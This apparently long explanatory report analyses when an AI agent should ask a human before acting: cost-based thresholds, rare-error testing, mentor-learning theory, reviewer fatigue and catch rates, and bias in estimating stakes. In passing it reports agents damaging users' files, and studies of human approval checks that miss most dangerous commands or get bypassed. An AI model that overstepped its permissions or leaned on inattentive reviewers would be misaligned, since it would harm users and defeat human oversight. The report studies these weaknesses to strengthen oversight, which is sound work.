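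A second remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. In the example with charts and contracts, an agent with a 1% doubt has a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying a contract. If it ignores chances below one in 1,000, only the $10 losses remain, and it deletes the folder without asking. It saves $2 by not asking but loses $10.10 on average. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Each of fifty contracts could have a chance of loss below the cutoff even though the chance of losing at least one is well above it. Weitzman calls such cutoffs "arbitrary and problematic" for much the same reason.

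The company could instead cap the chance of disaster. For example, it could require that an agent have no more than a 1% chance per year of causing any loss above $100,000. The agent then doesn't have to multiply a tiny probability by a vast loss. But under the cap, a $100,001 loss counts the same as a $100 million one, and the cap doesn't reflect how much work the agent gives up to comply. Someone also still has to estimate the probability. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) reviews two methods that guarantee an agent will satisfy safety limits it doesn't know at first. Both assume that the agent starts with a policy it knows to be safe, that someone periodically resets it, and that it can observe how much harm it does.

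For office agents, the best of these remedies is probably a real limit on access, because it works even if the company's probability estimates are wrong.

### Checking a threshold of one in 100,000

For the $200,000 folder, the basic formula gives a threshold of one in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that an agent is wrong less often than that, a company would need about 300,000 trials without an error. If the error rate were exactly one in 100,000, the probability of *n* correct decisions in a row would be (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches about 299,600. In general, the required number of error-free trials is about three divided by the threshold.

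| Folder | Asking threshold | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10% | 29 |
| $2,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| $200,000 | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

A single error in the last row would raise the requirement to about 474,000 trials. At two and a half minutes each, 300,000 checks by a person would take 12,500 hours and cost about $600,000, three times the value of the folder.

The trials must also resemble the agent's real work. A company that tests the agent without any legal folders learns little about how often it misjudges them. The company may also replace the model before finishing the test. Trout and colleagues make a similar point about insurance. Insurers usually offer limited cover at first and expand it as they collect data on losses, but the researchers expect this approach to fail for AI agents because the data will always lag behind the technology.

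Testers can learn from near misses as well as errors. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that fails on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss the failure, but ten billion user prompts would trigger it about a hundred times. An earlier method, by Jones and colleagues, scores how close the model comes to failing on each test prompt, then uses the highest scores to estimate the worst case among many more prompts.

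The extrapolation assumes that the probability of a high score falls roughly exponentially, which isn't true of a Pareto tail. It also assumes that the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model's reply to a toxic message from a real user would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst case was too low for all eleven models.

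They then trained models to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly used a small set of tasks to forecast the worst scores in a large set, and penalized the error. In their two main experiments, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. So a company may be able to choose a model whose rare failures are easier to predict, but it would still need a score that reflects how close the agent came to a serious mistake.

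### When the estimate itself may be wrong

Suppose the agent opens the access log for the $200,000 folder, sees that nobody has used the folder for years, and calculates a doubt of one in a million. That is a tenth of the threshold, so the agent can act alone if the calculation is right. But the calculation may be wrong, for instance because the log doesn't record people who open files through a desktop shortcut.

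Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters for very small probabilities. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument about its probability is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That figure is only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of the disaster *X* if the report's argument *A* is sound. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability of disaster is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

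A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They note that an argument can go wrong in its underlying theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. Even simple arithmetic goes wrong more often than people expect. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong.

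In the file store, suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has misunderstood the log, and that if it has, there is a 10% chance that someone needs the folder. Misunderstanding the log then accounts for a 0.1% chance that someone needs the folder, which is 100 times the threshold. The agent should therefore ask, even if it estimated from the log that the chance was one in a billion. For the $20 folder, which has a threshold of 10%, the extra 0.1% doesn't change the decision.

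Greater uncertainty could lower an estimate as well as raise it, but when the estimate is already close to zero, almost all other possible values are higher.

Suppose the agent also finds what looks like an identical copy of the folder elsewhere, and this second check has an independent 1% chance of being misleading. The chance that both checks are flawed is then one in 10,000, and the agent's overall doubt falls to about one in 91,000, which is still slightly above the threshold. But if both checks depend on the same faulty list of files, the second adds almost nothing.

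If a folder is valuable enough, the threshold will be below the lowest level of doubt the agent can justify. The agent must then always ask or decline, even though the rule in theory lets it act when it is sure enough.

### A thousand small risks

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of disaster. The chance that none causes a disaster is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore 63%, although each action looks safe by itself. If the agent asks about every action and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, the chance of at least one disaster is still 18%.

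This doesn't always mean the threshold should be lower. If each disaster costs $1,000, asking every time would cost more than it saves, as with the 900 folders where the doubt was 0.05% and an error cost $2,000. *CASEL* notes that expected losses add up the same way whether or not the risks are independent, and it includes an optional ledger that keeps a running total across an agent's actions.

Independence does affect how the losses are spread. If all 1,000 actions rely on the same piece of code, there may be a 99.9% chance that nothing goes wrong and a 0.1% chance that everything does. The expected number of disasters is still one, the same as if the actions were independent. But a company that could survive one $1,000 loss, or even five, might not survive a thousand of them on the same day. *L* then has to include the cost of bankruptcy, which lowers the threshold.

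Repetition also matters if the first disaster ends the work, because an agent with more actions left has more to lose and should ask more readily. Suppose each action is worth $10 and the company would shut the agent down permanently after one disaster. Before the first of 1,000 actions, a disaster would forfeit almost $10,000 of future benefits. Even if it did no other harm, the agent should ask a question that costs $2 when the probability of disaster is above about 0.02%. With ten actions left, a disaster would forfeit only about $100, so the threshold rises to about 2%.

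A cap on total risk is even more demanding. To keep the chance of any disaster below 1% over 1,000 independent actions, the risk of each action must be at most about one in 100,000. The company then needs 300,000 error-free trials to check that the agent meets the cap.

### Learning what is safe by asking

The calculations so far treat the agent's doubt as fixed. But an agent can learn from the answers it gets, so it might ask a lot at first and less later. Plaut, Zhu and Russell study when such an agent can avoid disaster without asking forever.

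In their model, the agent faces a long series of situations. In each one it either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows it what to do. The payoff from an action is the probability that it doesn't cause a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs over all steps, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. A single payoff of zero makes the whole product zero. Most learning theory instead adds payoffs, so many good steps can compensate for a bad one.

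The agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as the number of steps grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help approaches zero.

The first result is that, in general, an agent cannot reliably avoid catastrophe if the share of decisions it asks about goes to zero. For every such agent, there are situations in which its regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor would be perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

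The proof represents each situation as a point on a line and divides the line into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The safe action in one section is unrelated to the safe action in any other, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking about one. The wrong action is only slightly dangerous, and least so near the edges of a section. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them.

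Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks a few hundred questions. No single wrong guess carries more than a 0.005% risk of catastrophe. But the agent guesses wrong on nearly half a million steps, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than one in 100,000.

Their second result is positive. Suppose the mentor follows a policy from a known set, and the set is simple enough that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn the policy if mistakes were harmless. Then there is an algorithm whose regret and share of questions both go to zero.

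The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor at random times to keep learning. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. The learning keeps the number of mistakes small, and the questions about unfamiliar situations keep each mistake from being very dangerous.

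But an agent that only avoids catastrophe may not be very useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that also have to do a job well. They begin with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that learns only by trying actions can't find out which is which without risking permanent failure.

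Here regret is the difference between the total rewards that the mentor and the agent would earn from the same starting point, so it includes the reward an agent loses at every step after it ends up in Hell. Under similar conditions, the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both go to zero, even though some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent.

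These agents ask when a situation is unfamiliar. They don't use a threshold of *c*/*L* because they have no estimate of the stakes and never observe the payoffs. An agent with more steps ahead of it asks about smaller differences from familiar situations, because it has more chances to cause a catastrophe.

### What the theorems assume

Both results compare the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, an agent that does equally well will too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists. Both results also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy and answers every question before the agent acts. A reviewer who misses 20% of errors or becomes careless after the hundredth question doesn't fit this description.

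The other main assumption is that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor would do in another situation, the extra risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. In the 2025 paper's example, two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure of distance would have to place the two spots far apart.

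The agent must be able to measure exactly how far each new situation is from those it has already asked about, though it doesn't need to be able to describe every situation. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

The number of questions is also an obstacle. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the 2025 paper's bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*^(1/(2*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of steps. Ignoring constant factors, the bound after a million steps is about 3% when *n* is 1 and 53% when *n* is 10. When *n* is 10, the bound takes 10^22 steps to fall to 10%. A real agent might need far fewer questions than the bound allows, especially if it is given examples of the mentor's decisions at the start, which is suggested as future work in the 2025 paper.

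In the file store, the similarity assumption is probably the most likely to fail. Two folders may have the same age, owner and type of name, and the mentor may have approved deleting the first. An agent that compares only those features will treat the second as familiar and delete it without asking, even if it holds the only copy of a contract.

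## Which actions should an agent ask about when human attention is limited?

In an earlier example, an agent had to decide whether to delete 1,000 folders. If losing a folder would cost $200,000, the agent should ask about all of them. At two and a half minutes each, a person would need almost 42 hours to answer. The formula includes the cost of that time but no limit on how much of it is available. If the only reviewer has one free hour, the agent can ask about only 24 folders and has to choose which.

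### Room for two questions

Suppose the agent can ask only *K* questions. Asking about an action it would otherwise carry out prevents an average loss of *hpL*, the expected loss *pL* times the reviewer's catch rate *h*. If every question has the same cost *c* and the reviewer never blocks a correct action, the agent should ask about the *K* actions with the largest *hpL*, leaving out any for which *hpL* is less than *c*.

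In the table, a question costs $2, the reviewer stops 80% of wrong deletions, and clearing out each folder is worth $50. Without a reviewer, the agent would delete all six folders.

| Folder | Error cost (*L*) | Doubt (*p*) | Loss a question prevents (*hpL*) | Threshold, no cap | Threshold, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | $20,000 | 0.2% | $32.00 | 0.0125% | 0.05% |
| Analysis | $2,000 | 1% | $16.00 | 0.125% | 0.5% |
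| Survey data | $2,000 | 0.5% | $8.00 | 0.125% | 0.5% |
| Reports | $200 | 3% | $4.80 | 1.25% | 5% |
| Charts | $20 | 20% | $3.20 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Drafts | $20 | 5% | $0.80 | 12.5% | 50% |

With no cap, the agent should ask about every folder except the drafts. With room for two questions, it should ask about the contracts and the analysis. The best question it has to give up is the one about the survey data, which would prevent an $8 loss at a cost of $2. Let *m* be this lost value, $6. Any other question now has to be worth *m* as well as *c*, so the threshold is

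*p\** = (*c* + *m*)/(*hL*).

The threshold is even lower for more valuable folders. If the survey data were worth $5,000, asking about it would prevent a $20 loss, and the agent would ask about it instead of the analysis.

But if all the stakes rise tenfold together, the thresholds stay the same and the agent asks the same two questions. Suppose each folder costs ten times as much to lose and is worth ten times as much to clear out. The question about the survey data now prevents an $80 loss, so *m* is $78. The threshold for the contracts is $80 divided by 80% of $200,000, which is still 0.05%. Without a cap, every threshold would have fallen to a tenth of its old value, and the agent would have asked about all six folders.

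When questions are capped, the agent's choice of which to ask depends on relative stakes. A company that marks every folder as critical gets no extra protection unless it also provides more human time. The higher stakes make that time more valuable, since a third question would add $78 instead of $6.

### Choosing the questions

The ranking by *hpL* applies only to actions that the agent would otherwise take. A $200,000 folder with a 1% doubt has an *hpL* of $1,600, far more than anything in the table. But the agent should leave that folder alone even if this reviewer approves the deletion, so asking about it would waste one of the two places.

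Questions also take different amounts of time. Suppose a lawyer needs 20 minutes to check the contracts, while the analysis, survey data, reports and charts take two and a half minutes each. Those four questions together prevent a $32 loss, the same as the contract check, in half the time. When time is the limit, the agent should rank questions by value per minute. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives a rule of this kind for sending cases from an AI to human reviewers on a fixed budget. The best rule solves a fractional knapsack problem, which is like filling a bag of limited size with the items that are worth the most for the space they take.

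An agent usually decides on its actions one at a time, so it has to estimate *m*, the value of saving a question for later. Suppose it has one question left and one more action to come, and asking about that later action is equally likely to be worth $2 or $30 after costs. Saving the question is then worth $16 on average, so the agent should ask now only if asking is worth more than $16 after costs. If no more actions are coming, *m* is zero and the threshold falls back to *c*/(*hL*).

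Limits on the number of questions an agent can ask have worked fairly well in simulations. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on customer-service tasks in which a simulated user revealed preferences only when asked. With no limit, the models asked 2.84 questions per session on average. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36% to 73%, and the models kept 86% to 94% of their task score. The measure of attention gave extra weight to questions that were hard to read or that the agent could have answered itself.

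A cap limits how many questions an agent asks but doesn't ensure that it asks the best ones. When the agent also checked each question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the demand on attention fell by another 13%, with little loss in score. Confirmations required by the task's rules didn't count toward the cap. The task score doesn't measure how much damage a failure does, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models saved their questions for the most damaging mistakes.

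### One dangerous command among many prompts

The value of a question also depends on whether the reviewer pays attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, describes a large test of this. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

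The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In actual use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans.

The company behind these results was testing its own product, and published them in an article where it argued for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% is between different people, and those who had reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. The programmer Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real, but asked for independent evidence for the article's separate claims about security.

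If the catch rate is roughly 13.6%, the threshold *c*/(*hL*) is about seven times as high as with a perfect reviewer. For the $2,000 folder and a $2 question, it rises from 0.1% to 0.74%, and at a catch rate of 5% it would be 2%. False blocks would raise the threshold further. Approval from a reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate is also weak evidence, since it lowers a 1% chance that the action is wrong only to about 0.87%.

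People may reject plans more often because plans are more often wrong or unwelcome, so the high rejection rate doesn't prove that people catch more errors in them. But one question about a plan can cover many actions. Suppose the agent wants to delete forty folders, each with an expected loss of $1. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors, a $2 question about one folder prevents only $0.80 of expected loss and isn't worth asking. A single question about the whole list, costing $10 of the reviewer's time, would prevent $32. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of the errors, that question prevents about $5 and isn't worth asking either.

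### Rare errors are easier to miss

An independent experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher catch rate. Participants without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. In one group, 34 people approved or denied each of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. The group blocked 59.6% of these and approved 94.1% of the actions the task required, so *h* was about 60% and *f* about 6%.

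The catch rate varied widely between actions and did not always rise with the stakes. Participants blocked a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time and an unrequested call to the airport 12% of the time. They blocked the permanent deletion of an old work file as often as a $12 insurance purchase, 65% of the time.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Yan's participants read descriptions in plain language and made only 18 decisions, whereas Anthropic's testers read technical commands and often saw many more prompts. Bad actions were also far more common in Yan's study, making up more than a third of the total.

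Research on visual search suggests that this last difference matters. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets that appear in 10% or fewer of images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also more likely to miss rare targets, and that the effect is hard to reduce.

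When an agent has a lower threshold for asking, a smaller share of its questions are about actual errors. The table uses the same 1,000 folders as before. The agent's doubt is 30% for 20 of them, 1% for 80, and 0.05% for the other 900.

| Error cost (*L*) | Questions asked | Expected errors among them | Share of questions that concern an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| $2,000 | 100 | 6.8 | 6.8% |
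| $200,000 | 1,000 | 7.25 | 0.7% |

Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of errors when the agent asks 100 questions but only 40% when it asks 1,000. On average, about 1.8 errors get through with 100 questions, including those in the folders the agent didn't ask about, and about 4.4 with 1,000. The extra 900 questions reduce the number of errors only if the catch rate stays above 75%. A threshold that is right for a reviewer with a fixed catch rate can therefore be too low for a real one. The agent can partly remedy this by listing the 100 doubtful folders separately, so the reviewer knows where errors are more likely.

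### What an early question costs later

Each question may also make the reviewer less careful with later ones. If the catch rate falls evenly from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, each prompt lowers it by 0.24 percentage points. Suppose the agent will later ask about an action that is too valuable to skip and has an expected loss of $1,000, such as a 0.5% chance of losing $200,000. A needless question early in the session then adds 0.24% of $1,000, or $2.40, to the expected loss from that action, which is more than the $2 cost of the question itself. If five such actions are coming, the needless question adds $12 to the total expected loss.

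The order of the questions matters for the same reason. Suppose one action has an expected loss of $1,000 and another has an expected loss of $100, and the agent asks about one at the start and the other after 50 prompts. If it asks about the $1,000 action first, the reviewer prevents an average of $175 in losses. In the opposite order, the average is $67.

The decline may be less even. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a finding that clinicians' acceptance of software alerts falls by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. If people responded to an agent's questions the same way, most of the decline would come from the first few questions.

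*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) builds fatigue into a system that decides whether software or a human should classify each image. The simulated human's accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up period, then falls with each case. During training, a penalty on asking, which plays the same role as *m*, rises whenever the system sends the human more cases than the budget allows. The system was more accurate than methods that assume the human's accuracy is constant, when the human handled the same share of cases. However, it weighted all errors equally, so nothing in its training favored saving the human's most accurate period for the most important cases.

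Fatigue can raise the false-block rate as well. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning, so their false-alarm rate rose from about 17% to 28%. If a file-store reviewer's false-block rate rose by as much, and the catch rate stayed at 80%, the threshold for asking about a $2,000 folder worth $50 to clear out would rise from about 0.7% to 1.0%.

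Mou and colleagues' system estimates an expert's current reliability from their recent right and wrong answers, and sends them fewer cases when their reliability drops. If an agent's action can wait, it may be better to hold the question until the reviewer has had a break.

### Approval as a habit

Over months, reviewers may also become less careful with agents in general. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code from AI agents on public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. But reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to cut back more on comments, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of habit.

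Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, but they don't support the hope that reviewers catch a larger share of bad actions when the stakes are higher.

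Some users turn off questions when they get too many, which reduces the catch rate to zero. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the action was approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt gave too little information, such as a command with no explanation of what it would do to the files. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

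An agent that learns from approvals can make the problem worse. After fifty approved deletions, it may stop asking because it has concluded that the user is happy for it to delete files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue.

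The right remedy depends on why people ignore an agent's questions. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible reasons why clinicians ignore alerts, which are having too much work and seeing the same alert too often. The agent should ask less when the reviewer is busy if the problem is overload, and avoid repeatedly asking about the same kind of action if the problem is repetition.

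A company can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting known errors among an agent's requests, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. If the reviewer catches 14 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between about 7% and 21%, which is enough to show that the company can't rely on the reviewer. The planted requests have to be harmless if approved, and reviewing them uses up attention too. In the visual search research, bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also caused more false alarms.

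### Several agents, one person

When several agents share one person, each agent's questions delay the others. In Wang and colleagues' model, each agent has a task with one missing fact. In each period, the agent can search its records for the fact or work on other parts of the task. It can also submit a question and keep working, then withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. A central controller is designed to minimize the total penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

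Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based only on an agent's own task always gives the best order for a person to answer several agents' questions.

In their example, the person is always available. Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and its answer has a 75% chance of being in the records. Task B has a delay cost of 1, and its answer has a 10% chance of being there. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.100 instead of 6.135. If there is also a task C, with a delay cost of 0.5 and an answer that only the person knows, the person should answer B first, which lowers the expected cost from 7.650 to 7.360. While the person answers B, A's agent will probably find its answer in the records, leaving the person free for C.

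Ranking by *hpL* avoids this difficulty only because it treats the value of each question as fixed.

Wang and colleagues' method estimates the loss from sharing the person by solving the problem exactly for each pair of tasks. Suppose two agents have no other work and can get their answers only from the person, who is available half the time. Whichever agent goes second waits two extra periods on average, so the less urgent one should go second. If each period of delay for that agent counts as a loss of 1, sharing the person creates a loss of 2.

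On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. Its costs were 18% to 31% lower than those of three simple rules, such as always asking or asking after one failed search. But it saved only about 1% compared with a policy that weighed each task's costs carefully and ignored the other tasks, so most of the gain in these small sets came from deciding sensibly when each agent should search or ask. With 48 tasks, taking the other agents into account saved about 12%.

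In another test, language-model agents chose suppliers for a company. When searching was expensive and the person was rarely available, the method saved 11% compared with the policy that ignored the other tasks. It saved nothing when searching was expensive but the person was always available.

The model assumes that every answer is correct, so it leaves out fatigue. It also doesn't let an agent act on a guess, so higher stakes matter only by making delay more harmful. If each answer also made the person less reliable, each question would leave other agents with less reliable answers as well as a longer wait, so agents should search longer before asking.

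## Can an agent's own estimates of stakes and reversibility be trusted?

The calculations so far have treated *L* as known, but an agent working alone usually has to estimate it. Because *p\** = *c*/*L*, an agent that underestimates *L* by a factor of ten uses a threshold ten times too high. If it values the $2,000 folder at $200, its threshold is 1% instead of 0.1%. If its doubt is 0.5%, it deletes the folder without asking, which saves the $2 cost of a question but has an expected loss of $10.

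A small error about reversibility can have a similar effect. A 95% chance of repair gave a threshold of 1.8% for moving the $2,000 folder to the trash. An agent that puts this chance at 99.5% will calculate an error cost of about $20 and a threshold of 10%. Its estimate is only 4.5 percentage points too high, but it lowers the estimated chance of an unrepaired loss tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%.

### Guessing too high and guessing too low

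If an agent overestimates *L*, it may ask an unnecessary question, which costs at most *c*. If it underestimates *L*, it may act when it should have asked, which costs *pL* − *c* on average. The table shows the most that each estimate can cost per action when the folder is really worth $2,000, a question costs $2 and the reviewer never errs.

| Agent's estimate of *L* | Threshold it uses | Most the error can cost per action |
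|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10% | $198 |
| $200 | 1% | $18 |
| $2,000 | 0.1% | $0 |
| $20,000 | 0.01% | $1.80 |
| $200,000 | 0.001% | $1.98 |

The gap is smaller across a whole batch of work, because needless questions add up. Suppose each folder in the earlier batch of 1,000 is worth $2,000. An agent that values each one at $20 doesn't ask before deleting the 80 folders with a 1% doubt, which costs an extra $18 per folder, or $1,440 in total. An agent that values each one at $200,000 also asks about the 900 folders with a 0.05% doubt. Each of those questions costs $1 more than it saves, so the agent wastes $900 and probably takes up some of the reviewer's attention needlessly.

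Inflating every estimate to be safe is a poor policy. If the reviewer is fallible, overestimating can even be a worse mistake than underestimating, because the agent may give up on the action altogether. With the reviewer who stops 80% of wrong deletions and 5% of right ones, a $50 benefit from deleting, and a 1% chance that the deletion is wrong, asking about the $2,000 folder is worth about $41. An agent that values the folder at $200,000 leaves it alone and loses the whole $41, while one that values it at $20 deletes it without asking and loses only about $11.50.

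### Unsure by a factor of ten

An agent may know the stakes only roughly. Suppose its middle estimate for a folder is $2,000, and it sees about a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies between $200 and $20,000. If the logarithm of *L* follows a bell curve, *L* has a *lognormal* distribution, and its average is the middle estimate multiplied by

e^(*σ*²/2),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Here one standard deviation is a factor of ten, so *σ* is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, and the multiplier is about 14. The agent should use an *L* of about $28,000, which gives a threshold of 0.007% instead of 0.1%.

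As with the charts and contracts, the formula needs the average loss, not the typical one. The figure is therefore well above the folder's middle estimate of $2,000, even though the folder will be worth less than $28,000 in seven cases out of eight.

The multiplier falls quickly as the estimate becomes more precise. It is 1.8 if one standard deviation is a factor of three, and 1.3 if it is a factor of two. It also depends on the rare, very large values. If no folder in the store can cost the company more than $200,000, the multiplier for a factor of ten drops from 14 to about 8. An agent that reports only one best guess leaves out both the spread and the rare large values, so its threshold will be too high even if its middle estimate is right.

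### The action that looks safest

An agent often compares several ways of doing a job and proposes the one that looks best. An action may look best partly because the agent has underestimated its harm. The actions it proposes will therefore tend to be more harmful than it thinks, even if its estimates for all the options are right on average.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. The online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their illustration, in which three options are each worth exactly zero. An analyst's estimates are right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

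Suppose an agent needs disk space and can get it by deleting any one of three folders. Each is worth $2,000, and one standard deviation of error in the agent's estimates is a factor of ten. If the agent picks the folder with the lowest estimate, that estimate will typically be about $300. With ten folders to choose from, it will typically be about $63, and the agent's threshold for asking will be 3.2% instead of the 0.1% it would use if it knew the folder was worth $2,000.

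The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a *Correction* to some of their simulated figures. If one of the folders is an obvious cache, the agent will probably pick it for a good reason.

Their remedy is to pull each estimate toward what is normal for options of that kind, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose folders like these typically cost $2,000 to lose, give or take a factor of ten, and the agent estimates $20 for one of them, also give or take a factor of ten. The two figures are equally reliable, so the new middle estimate is $200, which is ten times the agent's estimate and a tenth of the typical loss. The average is higher, about $750, because of the remaining uncertainty. This gives a threshold of about 0.27%, compared with 10% from the agent's raw estimate.

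*Valuing Winners* (2026) studies the same bias in experiments that compare several treatments, and shows that the best correction depends on whether the decision maker wants to pick the right treatment or to know what the chosen one is worth. Likewise, an agent that undervalues every folder by the same factor may still pick the right one to delete, but it will use the wrong threshold when deciding whether to ask.

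A company can also get a new estimate of the chosen action's stakes and reversibility from an independent source. A second copy of the same model reading the same file names does not count as independent.

### Do models react to stakes and reversibility?

Better estimates help only if they change what the agent does. Pochampally tested this in October 2026 with 156 short scenarios. Each gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. The core of the test is 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one feature. Twelve pairs vary the stakes and twelve vary reversibility, for example by replacing a move to the trash with a permanent deletion. The other 24 vary either whether the user requested the action or whether other people will see the result.

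Ten models judged every scenario five times. Making the action irreversible lowered their rate of acting by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. The last two columns of the table come from a follow-up in which the same models worked on 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools.

| Model | Drop in acting, higher stakes (points) | Drop in acting, irreversible (points) | Asks permission when judging | Asks the user when acting |
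|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7 | 46.7 | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.0 | 45.0 | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.0 | 63.3 | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0 | 16.7 | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.3 | 16.7 | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7 | 26.7 | 23.4% | 5.7% |
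| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 15.0 | 36.7 | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.0 | 20.0 | 47.5% | 4.2% |

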